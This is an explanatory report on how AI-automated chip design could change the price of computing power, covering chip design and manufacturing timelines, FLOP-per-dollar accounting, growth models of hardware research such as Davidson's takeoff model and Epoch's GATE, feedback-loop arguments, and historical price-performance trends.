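# AI-automated chip design and the price of computing power

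## How AI chips are designed, made and priced

In AI-automated chip design, AI systems do work that chip engineers otherwise do themselves: choosing a processor's architecture, writing the code that describes its circuits, checking that code, and arranging the circuits on silicon. Some of the resulting processors train and run AI models, so AI now helps design the hardware that later AI will run on. Progress in AI has depended heavily on computation, and the amount a developer can afford depends on its price. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy therefore depend partly on how much faster computing gets cheaper if AI does the design work.

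The effect of AI-automated chip design on the price of computing power depends partly on how much of the process of getting a chip into a data centre counts as design. The relevant chips are AI accelerators, which carry out many of a neural network's multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) dominate the market. Google also has its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium.

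### From specification to layout file

A design begins as a specification of what the chip has to compute, how fast, and within what limits of power and cost. Architects then decide how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory sits beside them, and how data travels between the two. They do much of this by testing options in simulation. *The Architecture 2.0 Moonshot* (2026), a chapter of a book on AI-assisted design from Harvard's engineering school, gives the example of an architect who wonders whether a larger cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) would help. The architect sets up a simulator, picks a set of benchmark programs, and tries a range of cache sizes. The architect then checks the energy estimates and how often the cache lacks the needed data, and rejects versions that help one program but hurt another, before adding the choice to the design.

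Engineers next write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit does on each tick of its clock. They write some blocks themselves and license others ready-made. At the same time, engineers check the design against its specification, a process called verification. They build testbenches, which are programs that feed inputs to a simulated circuit and compare its outputs with the correct ones. For some parts of the logic, they also construct formal proofs.

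Verification takes so much effort because a chip company can't patch its product after release, as a software company can, and has to make the chip again. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a paper from the chip-design company Verkor, reports that verification is commonly estimated to take more than half of total spending. It puts the price of a single tape-out (the handover of a finished design to the factory) at tens of millions of dollars. Verkor's follow-up paper, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), estimates that the masks alone cost more than $30 million at TSMC's 2 nm node (generation of manufacturing technology).

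Even so, most chips need correcting after the first attempt. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5 percent of respondents on chip projects had a first version that was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. The rest needed at least one "respin", a corrected design that goes back to the factory. Siemens EDA's summary of the survey reports that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects run late. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits if the problem looks large, and the study does not explain the fall since 2024. But respondents were recruited the same way in both years, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

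Once the RTL works as intended, software tools convert it into a physical layout. Logic synthesis comes first. It maps the RTL to a library of gates and produces estimates of area and timing, according to *InCoder-32B* (2026), a paper on a code-writing model for industrial work. Floorplanning then assigns regions of the chip to the large blocks, placement fixes the position of each cell, and routing draws the wires. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate these tools, describes the same steps, which end in a layout file in a format called GDSII. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the tools, known as electronic design automation (EDA) tools.

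Designers sometimes have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if a signal arrives too late after routing, they may have to change the RTL. Krishna and colleagues call a last-minute change of this kind the most expensive and painful part of the process, because it undoes finished work and may add new bugs.

AI is entering a field that already has a good deal of automation. Software took over the translation of RTL into gates in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *The Architecture 2.0 Moonshot*. The remaining human work is mostly deciding what to build, writing the RTL, finding bugs and steering the tools. *AIChipBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on accelerator design, notes that researchers have applied language models to several of these tasks, including writing RTL, verification and scripting EDA tools.

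This process takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Krishna and colleagues write that bringing a leading-edge design to market takes 18 to 36 months, hundreds of engineers and well over $400 million. They present these figures as common industry knowledge, not as measurements. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, reported a faster development cycle of nine months for OpenAI's first chip.

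Companies differ in how much of their chip design they do alone. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says that 31,000 of its roughly 42,000 employees work in research and development. The *Methodology* for the research institute Epoch AI's data on chip components says that Google works with Broadcom on its TPUs, and that Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, has help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip.

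### From wafer to data centre

Every chip design is made for one factory process. The factory, or fab, supplies a process design kit, which contains the rules and models that the layout has to follow. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs on its 4 nm-class process, Amazon's Trainium2 on 5 nm, and Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 on 3 nm.

After tape-out, mask makers turn the layout into photomasks, plates that work as stencils for light. The fab coats a 300 mm silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask, and etches away material where the pattern leaves it exposed. It repeats this with different materials and masks, first to form the transistors and then the metal wiring above them, over hundreds of steps. TSMC and Samsung make Nvidia's wafers on machines from specialist equipment makers such as ASML in the Netherlands,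 the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems that print the finest layers. A 3 nm wafer spends about three to four months in the fab, according to Meishi Journal's *3奈米晶圓廠建廠時程大解密*, though this is a rough figure from a minor outlet.

A finished wafer holds dozens of usable accelerator dies. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting apart the dies takes one to four weeks for Nvidia's chips. Advanced packaging then joins the processor die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base, so that data has only millimetres to travel. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make the memory. The packaging is usually done with TSMC's process, CoWoS, and subcontractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test Nvidia's final products. Packaging, assembly and final testing together take about eight weeks. Packaging and memory have limited supply more than processor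 dies have. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies.

In total, a chip takes about 22 to 29 weeks, or five to seven months, to go from bare wafer to finished product if there is no wait for a production slot. Buyers often do have to wait, and Nvidia has seen lead times of more than 12 months for some supplies. Installation takes more time. NVIDIA (2026) presents it as an achievement that a system of more than 1,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs for the drug company Eli Lilly took "just four months" to assemble.

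These durations limit how much time faster design can save. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. Suppose a chip takes 18 months from specification to first shipment, and AI cuts the design time to zero. The five to seven months in factories remain, so the chip ships in about a third of the time. If the first version fails, each respin requires new masks and another three or four months to process the wafers.

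The interval between generations differs from the time it takes to develop each one. Nvidia now aims to release new data-centre systems every year. If each takes 18 to 36 months to develop, two or three must be in progress at once. Halving the development time would let Nvidia start each one later, with more recent knowledge of what customers want, but would not by itself double the number of generations.

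### What a dollar of hardware buys

FLOP per dollar is the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, a basic arithmetic step such as an addition. Data sheets give speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. So:

FLOP per dollar = FLOP/s × seconds of use ÷ price in dollars

Nvidia's H100 is no longer its newest chip, but its price is better documented than most. Epoch AI puts it at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Epoch measures performance in bit-operations, the peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. On that measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, 5.88 times the H100's figure at its 2025 price. The H100 therefore delivers about 6.1 × 10¹¹ per dollar, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ for the whole chip. This is equivalent to a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit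 numbers, or twice that for 8-bit numbers.

The table's FLOP-per-dollar figures are based on either an owner running the chip continuously for four years or a customer renting it for $2 an hour. Both are round numbers for illustration.

| How the H100 is counted | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, bought at $26,000, peak speed | 9.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 16-bit, bought at $26,000, peak speed | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ |
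| 16-bit, bought at $30,000, peak speed | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 16-bit, bought at $26,000, 40% of peak | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 16-bit, rented at $2 an hour, peak speed | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 16-bit, rented at $2 an hour, 40% of peak | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 13, although both describe the same chip. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a 13-fold improvement would take between six and seven years. A comparison that switches conventions partway through can therefore show a trend where none exists.

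Lower precision is hard to account for because only some models benefit from it. A model that works just as well with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones gets twice the operations from the same chip, but a model that needs 16 bits gains nothing. Epoch's measure gives the H100 the same score in both cases, so a chip doesn't score higher just for offering shorter numbers, but the measure also omits the gain for models that can use them.

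The purchase price covers only the accelerator card or module, while rent also covers the server, the electricity, the building and the owner's profit. That is why the assumed rent of $2 an hour is well above the 74 cents an hour that a $26,000 chip costs over four years. Purchase prices are also not directly comparable between companies. Epoch uses market prices for Nvidia, which include Nvidia's profit margin, but for Google and Amazon it uses roughly what they pay their manufacturing partners. Some of the TPU's 5.88-fold lead therefore comes from this difference in accounting, and an outside buyer would see a smaller lead.

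Chips also run below their peak speed in practice because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 percent of peak when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model. Better software, memory or networking can raise that share without changing the peak speed on the data sheet, so a series based on peak speeds will miss some of the improvement that users get.

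### Design time, design cost and chip quality

AI could change how long a chip takes to design, how much the design costs, or how good the chip is. These changes have very different effects on FLOP per dollar, but announcements about AI in chip design tend not to distinguish between them.

Releasing a chip six months early gives buyers the same chip sooner. If computing power per dollar grows 49 percent a year, buyers at any given date would get about 22 percent more for their money than otherwise, but this is a one-time gain, and growth then continues at the old rate. For the growth rate to rise, successive generations have to arrive at shorter intervals, each with as large an improvement as before. Some of that improvement comes from new process nodes, which fabs develop on their own timetable.

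A company pays for a chip's design once, however many copies it makes. A $400 million design adds $400 to the cost of each chip if the company makes a million of them, and $40,000, more than the price of an H100, if it makes 10,000. Cheaper design therefore matters most for chips that sell in small numbers. Krishna and colleagues point out that companies pass over many possible designs because the volume would be too low. A chip built for one narrow task can do it with less silicon and power than a general one, so cheaper design could raise FLOP per dollar indirectly, by making more specialised chips worth building.

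Only an improvement in design quality directly changes how many FLOP a given piece of silicon delivers. If a better layout fits the same circuit into 10 percent less area, the fab gets about 11 percent more dies from each wafer, ignoring defects and edge waste. The cost of the finished accelerator falls by less than 10 percent, because its memory and packaging cost the same as before. A better architecture might instead keep the arithmetic units busier, which raises achieved speed but not peak speed.

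A design team can trade time savings for chip quality. Engineers who finish a layout in a week instead of a month can ship early, or they can spend the other three weeks trying alternatives and ship a better chip. Evidence that AI saves time is therefore only weak evidence that it improves quality. To show better quality, the chip has to be faster, smaller or use less power than the one people would have designed without the AI.

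### Where chips enter a forecast

Forecasts of AI progress often work with effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It breaks down as follows:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Algorithmic efficiency is the computation that a base year's methods needed for a given result, divided by the computation that this year's methods need. If this year's methods need a third as much, it equals three. A developer who spends $1 billion at 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar gets 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP of physical computation. With an algorithmic efficiency of three, that is 5.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Effective compute is the product of the budget, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, so doubling any one of them doubles it.

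An Epoch AI analysis cited by IAPS attributes about 27 percent of the growth in training compute so far to better chips, 33 percent to longer training runs and 40 percent to using more chips. If these are shares of the growth rate, AI that doubled the pace of chip improvement and changed nothing else would raise the growth rate of training compute by about 27 percent. This estimate is rough because the 27 percent refers to performance per chip, not per dollar.

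The terms also affect each other. Developers may spend more on computation when it is cheaper, which would add to the effect of a better chip. But when packaging and memory limit how many accelerators manufacturers can make, the seller of a better chip can charge more for it, so part of the gain goes to the seller's margin instead of increasing FLOP per dollar.

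## Growth models: how forecasts turn chip research into cheaper compute

A forecast of effective compute needs a growth rate for FLOP per dollar, and the simplest way to get one is to extend the past trend. But the forecast price of computing then doesn't depend on how good AI gets at designing chips. Several forecasters have therefore made FLOP per dollar depend on how much research goes into hardware. If AI adds to that research, computing gets cheaper faster, which lets developers train and run more AI.

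These forecasters use equations from what economists call semi-endogenous growth models, in which research drives progress but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Progress therefore slows unless research effort keeps growing. In these forecasts, the effect of AI chip design depends on how much extra research improves hardware, and on how much research AI adds when it can do only some of the work.

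### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how quickly AI could go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. For the hardware part, Davidson compared past spending on hardware R&D with past gains in FLOP per dollar. Each doubling of cumulative spending went with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar:

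FLOP per dollar ∝ (cumulative hardware R&D)⁵

Cumulative spending is everything the industry has spent up to a given date. It had recently been growing by about 5 percent a year. If the historical relationship holds, FLOP per dollar then grows by about 25 percent a year and doubles roughly every three years. (These are continuous growth rates, like the others from these models. A continuous rate of 25 percent comes to 28 percent over a full year.)

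Faster growth in annual spending takes a long time to affect FLOP per dollar, which depends on cumulative spending. Davidson expects annual hardware R&D to grow by about 17 percent a year once companies and governments recognise how valuable advanced AI could be. If cumulative spending also grew by about 17 percent a year, FLOP per dollar would double every 0.8 years. But the cumulative total includes decades of earlier research, so its growth rate would take about eight years to pass 10 percent.

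A sudden jump in research has a quicker effect. If AI doubled annual research effort overnight, and the effort then kept growing by 5 percent a year, the formula above implies that growth in FLOP per dollar would jump from 25 to 50 percent a year. As the larger effort built up the cumulative total, that growth rate would fall back to about 36 percent after ten years. By then, a dollar would buy about five times as much computation as it would have otherwise.

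Davidson's full model gives less than this. It includes a penalty for "stepping on toes", so 100 researchers make less progress in one year than 10 make in ten. It also includes a delay between research and finished chips, and a ceiling on FLOP per dollar, with returns that worsen as chips approach it.

### When AI does only some of the research

AI is unlikely to take over all hardware research at once. Davidson therefore divides research into tasks and assumes that AI can do a growing share of them as developers use more effective compute in training. If AI has automated a share x of the tasks, the amount of research done each year rises by a factor of at least

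1/(1 − x)

and at most

1/(1 − x)³

The lower bound comes from researchers changing tasks. If AI automates half of the tasks, all the researchers can work on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. As long as AI keeps pace on its half, total output doubles.

The upper bound adds the effect of having far more AI workers than human ones. With unlimited AI labour, the automated tasks no longer limit research, but it still needs the tasks that only people can do. The parameter ρ describes how far extra work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. The exponent in the upper bound is 1 + 1/(−ρ), which is 3 at Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ. If tasks were harder to substitute and ρ were −1, the exponent would be 2, and automating half of the tasks would raise output at most fourfold instead of eightfold. Davidson describes his evidence for ρ as only weakly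 relevant.

Both bounds assume that researchers can switch tasks immediately. Davidson lists this among the model's limitations and notes that it matters more when AI automates whole jobs than when it automates parts of them. That makes it a serious problem for chip design. An engineer who writes RTL can't start improving lithography machines as soon as AI takes over RTL. The money doesn't move easily either, because the savings go to Nvidia or AMD, while much of the remaining research happens at TSMC and ASML.

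If nobody switches tasks, the same equation gives an upper bound of 1/(1 − x)² and a lower bound of 1 (no gain).

| Share of tasks automated | Research output if people switch tasks | Research output if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 to 1.95 times | 1 to 1.6 times |
| 30% | 1.4 to 2.9 times | 1 to 2 times |
| 50% | 2 to 8 times | 1 to 4 times |
| 75% | 4 to 64 times | 1 to 16 times |

These multipliers describe the initial effect of automation. Faster research also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the boost to progress shrinks over time. Davidson's simulation includes this decline, but the two formulas do not.

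Some research tasks need physical equipment and can't be done by thinking alone, so even unlimited AI would not speed up research without limit. Davidson guesses that if AI automated all cognitive tasks and no equipment were added, hardware research would go about 100 times faster, while GDP would rise only about sixfold. He calls his estimate of these bottlenecks a "wild guess". The hundredfold figure covers research on manufacturing processes and factory equipment as well as chip design, so it can't serve as an estimate of what AI chip designers would achieve by themselves.

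In Davidson's simulations, most of the speed-up in hardware progress comes very late. A decade before AI can do all cognitive tasks, the median doubling time for FLOP per dollar is 3.1 years. It falls to 2.7 years with five years to go, 1.2 years with two years to go, and 0.3 years with one year to go. That last figure is less than four months, which is shorter than the time a chip now spends in factories, so manufacturers would have to work much faster or overlap several generations of chips.

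Davidson also tested which assumptions most affect the speed of the transition. The seven he lists include the return to software research but not the return to hardware research. The top two are the computation needed to train fully capable AI and the gap between that amount and what the 20 percent level needs. The penalty for adding researchers in parallel is third.

### The hardware equation in GATE

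Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates the world economy as AI takes over more work. In its hardware equation, H is the number of FLOP a year that a dollar of hardware can perform. Multiplying H by the years a chip stays in use gives FLOP per dollar, so the two grow at the same rate if chips last equally long. The equation is

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is annual spending on hardware R&D. The default values are:

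| Symbol | Default | Role |
|---|---|---|
| H at the start | 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar | Roughly an H100 at $40,000 |
| I at the start | $100 billion a year | Worldwide hardware R&D |
| λ | 0.14 | How strongly growth responds to spending |
| φ | 0.0769 | How much harder progress gets as H rises |
| θ | 0.192 | A constant that makes growth start at 27.5% a year |

With λ at 0.14, doubling R&D spending raises the growth rate by only about 10 percent, from 27.5 to 30.3 percent a year. With φ at 0.0769, a tenfold improvement in hardware lowers the growth rate by 16 percent.

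Epoch AI then multiplies the growth rate by a term for physical limits:

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_start)

This term equals 1 at the start and falls to 0 when H reaches its maximum, H_max. By default the maximum is 100,000 times the starting value, so each tenfold improvement removes a fifth of the original growth rate. After the first tenfold improvement, the ceiling and φ together would cut growth from 27.5 percent a year to about 18 percent if R&D spending stayed constant.

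The value of λ is uncertain. Epoch AI gets it by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35. The 0.4 comes from research on Stockfish, a chess program that had by far the best data on how labour turned into progress. The 0.35 reflects the assumption that money buys research labour at a diminishing rate, so doubling the budget buys only about 27 percent more labour. Epoch AI describes its reliance on the Stockfish estimate as weak, and allows values of λ from 0.0625 to 1. At the top of that range, doubling R&D spending would double the growth rate.

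λ and φ also appear to be mismatched. In this kind of model, λ divided by φ gives the long-run return to research, the number of doublings of H that follow one doubling of research input. Epoch AI takes a return of 5.2 from Davidson's work and divides 0.4 by 5.2 to get a φ of 0.0769. But the equation uses a λ of 0.14, and 0.14 divided by 0.0769 is 1.8. So with the default settings, doubling R&D spending eventually leads to 1.8 doublings of FLOP per dollar, about a third of the return Epoch AI started from.

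The lower return makes sense if 5.2 is the return to research labour, since doubling spending buys less than a doubling of labour. But Davidson describes his figure of about five as a return to spending. If so, the historical estimate already includes the discount for money, and φ should be 0.14 divided by 5.2, or about 0.027. The higher return also fits past growth better. To keep hardware improving by 27.5 percent a year, before the ceiling has any effect, R&D spending would have to grow by about 15 percent a year with the default settings, but by only about 5 percent with a return of 5.2. The second figure matches Davidson's estimate of how fast cumulative spending has grown in the recent past. However, Epoch AI mentions lowering λ as a way to get more conservative results, so the low return may be partly intentional.

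The mismatch makes a large difference in the long run. Without a ceiling, a permanent doubling of research would eventually raise FLOP per dollar 3.5-fold with a return of 1.8, and about 37-fold with a return of 5.2. But most of that gain would take decades. In the first few years, H has not risen enough for φ to matter much, and the choice between 0.14 and 0.4 for λ matters more.

*GATE* doesn't represent AI chip designers directly, because its research input is total R&D spending, with no split between human and AI labour. In the model, AI speeds up hardware progress only by making the economy richer, which leaves more money for research. If AI did the same design work for a tenth of the price, nothing in the equation would change unless the user raised the research input by hand.

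Better hardware also spreads slowly in *GATE* because it improves only new chips, whereas better algorithms immediately make every installed chip more effective. The model retires about 30 percent of computing capacity each year, so an advance in chip design would take several years to reach most of the hardware in use. Buying new chips faster raises the cost per chip, since suppliers can't expand quickly.

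### Putting automated chip design into the equation

Combining Davidson's bounds with the *GATE* equation gives a rough idea of what automated chip design could do in its first years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that chip design makes up 30 percent of the tasks in hardware R&D, and AI takes over all of it. Davidson's bounds then imply that research input rises by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9. Raising these multipliers to the power λ and multiplying by 27.5 percent gives the new growth rates.

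| Research input | Growth a year, λ = 0.14 | Growth a year, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 1.4 times | 29% | 32% |
| 2.9 times | 32% | 42% |
| 100 times | 52% | 174% |

For comparison, the last row uses Davidson's guess for all cognitive work in hardware research. With the default λ, even a hundredfold increase in research doesn't quite double the rate of progress.

If chip design were fully automated, FLOP per dollar would double every 2.2 to 2.4 years with the lower λ and every 1.6 to 2.2 years with the higher λ, compared with every 2.5 years at the original rate. If these growth rates lasted for five years, a dollar would then buy 7 to 25 percent more computation with the lower λ than it would have at the original rate. With the higher λ, it would buy between 23 percent more and about twice as much.

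The column with λ at 0.4 is probably the better match for this question. The lower value includes a discount because extra money buys relatively little extra labour, but Davidson's multipliers measure the amount of research work done, whatever it costs, so the discount shouldn't apply here. However, the 0.4 figure comes from a chess program. If design engineers couldn't move to other research, the range for this λ would be 27.5 to 37 percent instead of 32 to 42 percent.

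Davidson's own formula gives a much larger effect. If annual research input rises by a factor of 1.4 to 2.9, the growth rates of cumulative research and FLOP per dollar at first rise by the same factor. FLOP per dollar would then grow by 36 to 73 percent a year instead of 25 percent, before accounting for the penalty for too many researchers working in parallel. In *GATE* that penalty is severe, because λ is well below 1. Whether ten times as many AI designers make progress ten times as fast or only slightly faster therefore matters as much as how many tasks they can do.

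These figures mix two models that define research differently. Davidson counts tasks and adds up research over time, while Epoch AI counts the dollars spent each year. The calculation also leaves out the time a new design takes to reach buyers, and assumes that an average design task improves FLOP per dollar as much as an average manufacturing research task. The results are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

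### How much of hardware R&D is chip design?

Company spending data offer one way to replace the illustrative 30 percent. *GATE* estimates worldwide hardware R&D using 2022 figures for five large companies.

| Company | R&D spending, 2022 | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $17.5 billion | Designs and makes chips |
| TSMC | $5.47 billion | Makes chips |
| Nvidia | $5.3 billion | Designs chips |
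| AMD | $5 billion | Designs chips |
| ASML | $3.4 billion | Makes factory equipment |

Epoch AI estimated the world total from these figures by assuming that about 100 companies do significant hardware R&D, and that the second-largest spends half as much as Intel, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. The sum is about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up to $100 billion. It allows that the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

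Nvidia and AMD, which outsource manufacturing, account for 28 percent of the five companies' spending. This puts design's share close to 30 percent, but only if none of Intel's research counts as design. If all of it did, the share would be 76 percent. If half did, the share would be 52 percent, and research input would rise by a factor of 2.1 to 9. Growth in FLOP per dollar would then rise from 27.5 percent a year to between 37 and 66 percent with λ at 0.4, or between 31 and 37 percent with λ at 0.14.

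Five companies are a poor sample of the industry, and these include no memory makers, no sellers of design tools and only one equipment maker. A chip company's R&D budget also covers software and other work besides circuit design. The figures predate the boom in AI chips, so the balance may have shifted a good deal since. They show that 30 percent is possible, but not that it is typical.

A deeper problem with spending shares is that the models need the share of tasks, and a task can hold up research even if it costs very little. If a cheap experiment takes three months in a fab, automating the expensive design work around it won't shorten those three months.

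### The chip-technology feedback loop

So far, this section has taken the amount of AI labour as given. But if AI improves chips, the same budget buys more computation, which can run more AI researchers, who can improve chips further. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this the chip-technology feedback loop. It distinguishes this loop from a software loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms, and a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more factories.

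Forethought counts new manufacturing processes and better lithography machines as chip technology, along with new chip designs, but not the physical work of building factories. The loop starts when AI automates all the cognitive work in the R&D departments of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies. It doesn't require more factories, because it works by making each chip better.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on the return to research. When FLOP per dollar doubles, a fixed budget can pay for twice as many AI researchers. If doubling the research more than doubles FLOP per dollar, each doubling takes less time than the one before, but if it raises FLOP per dollar by less than that, each doubling takes longer and progress slows.

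Davidson's return of about five is far above the threshold of one. Forethought expects the relevant return to be lower, because Davidson's figure counts all inputs to hardware research, and AI would supply only the cognitive ones. The return would fall further as chips got closer to physical limits. Even so, Forethought puts the chance that the chip-technology loop could sustain acceleration without help from the other loops at about 65 percent. It gives about 50 percent for software alone and about 75 percent for software and chip technology together. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation or conflict.

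The 65 percent doesn't apply to AI that only designs chips. If chip design is 30 percent of research and AI works at the same pace as people, 1 percent more AI labour adds about 0.3 percent to total research input. With a return of five, that raises FLOP per dollar by 1.5 percent, enough for the loop to accelerate at first. But as AI labour accumulates in design, the remaining tasks limit research more. With Davidson's value for ρ, the loop drops below the threshold once each design task gets about three times as much labour as each of the others. With the return of 1.8 that follows from *GATE*'s defaults, the loop never reaches the threshold. In either case, research input can't rise more than 2.9-fold, however many AI designers there are.

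Each cycle of the loop also takes time. Forethought estimates that companies would need months to bring new technology into chip factories, and then many months to make enough new chips. Training a new AI model, the main delay in the software loop, takes about three months. The chip-production loop requires new factories, which take years to build.

Chip design is one of the faster parts of the chip-technology loop. According to Forethought, factories can often start printing a new design immediately, while an advance at ASML has to be built into new machines that fabs then have to install. Forethought therefore expects AI developers who run out of quick software gains to turn next to improvements that don't require changes to factories, such as better Nvidia chip designs. So automated design could bring gains relatively early, but they would run out unless AI also automated research on manufacturing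 processes and equipment.

Forethought expects hardware research to be automated later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from experienced researchers to their apprentices and is hard to find in training data. AI companies can study their own programmers' work, but semiconductor specialists work elsewhere. The tasks are also more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. These obstacles seem smaller for chip design than for the rest of hardware research, since simulators and design tools can check much of the work.

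### Recent forecasts leave hardware research out

Some of the best-known recent forecasts don't include this loop. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI software research. Computing power grows in the model, but AI doesn't affect how fast. The December 2025 version leaves out automation of hardware R&D, chip production and the wider economy.

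The developers don't give an explicit reason for this, but they designed the model mainly to predict how AI speeds up software research, and they mention that hardware has longer lead times. They write that these omissions make the model underestimate the probability that the transition from automated coding to superintelligence will take less than ten years.

Eli Lifland, one of the developers, uses his own judgement to correct for this. His version of the model gave a 43 percent chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years. He raised that to 60 percent, and the automation of hardware and the economy was among his main reasons. He raised the chance of it happening within one year by less, from 26 to 30 percent. The smaller increase is reasonable because research done in the first few months would have little time to turn into chips.

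In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project again left out hardware R&D automation, and remarked that including it would make takeoffs of five years or longer "quite unlikely". A takeoff here is the period from the automation of coding to AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another developer, Brendan Halstead, adjusted for the omission by capping the takeoff in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped, with all four options equally likely. These adjustments make the forecasts faster, but they don't include an estimate of how much AI would improve FLOP per dollar.

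METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, takes a similar approach in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its simplified version of the AI Futures Model gives a median date of late 2032 for the automation of more than 99 percent of AI R&D. METR assumed that computing power would keep growing at its current rate, and the model reaches early dates without including a faster chip-technology loop.

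The two older models do include hardware research, and their forecasts have moved closer to those of the newer models. Davidson's median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. According to the AI Futures Project, the Full Takeoff Model now gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated inputs, and *GATE* gives 2034 with its median settings. The Full Takeoff Model's date moved because computing power and algorithms had improved faster than Davidson expected. This faster improvement is not evidence that AI has sped up chip research, since more spending on chips also increases the available computing power.

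Leaving out hardware research matters most if the transition to advanced AI is slow. If the transition takes a few months, nearly all the work will run on chips that people designed and ordered before it began. If it takes five years or more, there is time to develop and manufacture a new chip, then use the AI that runs on it to help design the next one.

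## The historical record: where past gains in FLOP per dollar came from

The growth models depend on the historical pattern that FLOP per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative hardware R&D. Whether automating chip design with AI could bring a similar return depends on where those gains came from. Some came from better chip designs, some from better factories, and others from using fewer bits to represent each number. Chip companies can repeat that last step only a few times because the number of bits is limited.

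### Epoch AI's price-performance series

Epoch AI's current series covers 24 AI chips sold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold and divides it by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

The average gives more weight to chips that sell well. Most of the money went to Nvidia, so the average is well below the best value available. Epoch fits an exponential curve to the 12 quarterly figures and gets a growth rate of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives 49 percent.

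Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year instead of 49. Part of the rise came without new chips. An H100 was 25 percent better value in late 2025 than in early 2023, because its price fell while other prices rose.

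Epoch also compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its GB300 of 2025. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is a gain of about 47 percent a year, close to the recent rate. Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that FLOP per dollar for machine-learning GPUs grew more slowly, at 39 percent a year, doubling every 2.1 years.

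### How much depends on shorter numbers

Epoch AI measures performance in bit-operations, so a chip doesn't score higher just because it uses shorter numbers, but the 37-fold gain still depends heavily on the number format. The table combines the price ratio of 5.5 with Epoch AI's data on peak speeds in each format.

| Numbers used | GB300 speed relative to P100 | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit on both chips | 9× | 1.6× |
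| 16-bit on both chips | 130× | 24× |
| Bit-operations (Epoch's measure) | 200× | 37× |
| 32-bit on the P100, 4-bit on the GB300 | 1,600× | 290× |

The last row depends on the inference that Epoch's 200-fold figure refers to the GB300's speed with 4-bit numbers. The ratio at 16 bits is only 130, so a shorter number format probably accounts for the rest.

The first row understates progress for AI, because developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training years ago. But it shows that the general-purpose circuits' performance per dollar improved by only about 5 percent a year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit speeds, so it leaves out most of what AI developers gained.

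Most of the jump from 9-fold to 130-fold comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single step, which Nvidia introduced in the V100 in 2017. On 16-bit numbers, the V100 reaches about 31 trillion FLOP/s without its tensor cores and about 120 trillion with them. Shorter numbers explain only a small part of the jump, since the P100 runs 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 32-bit.

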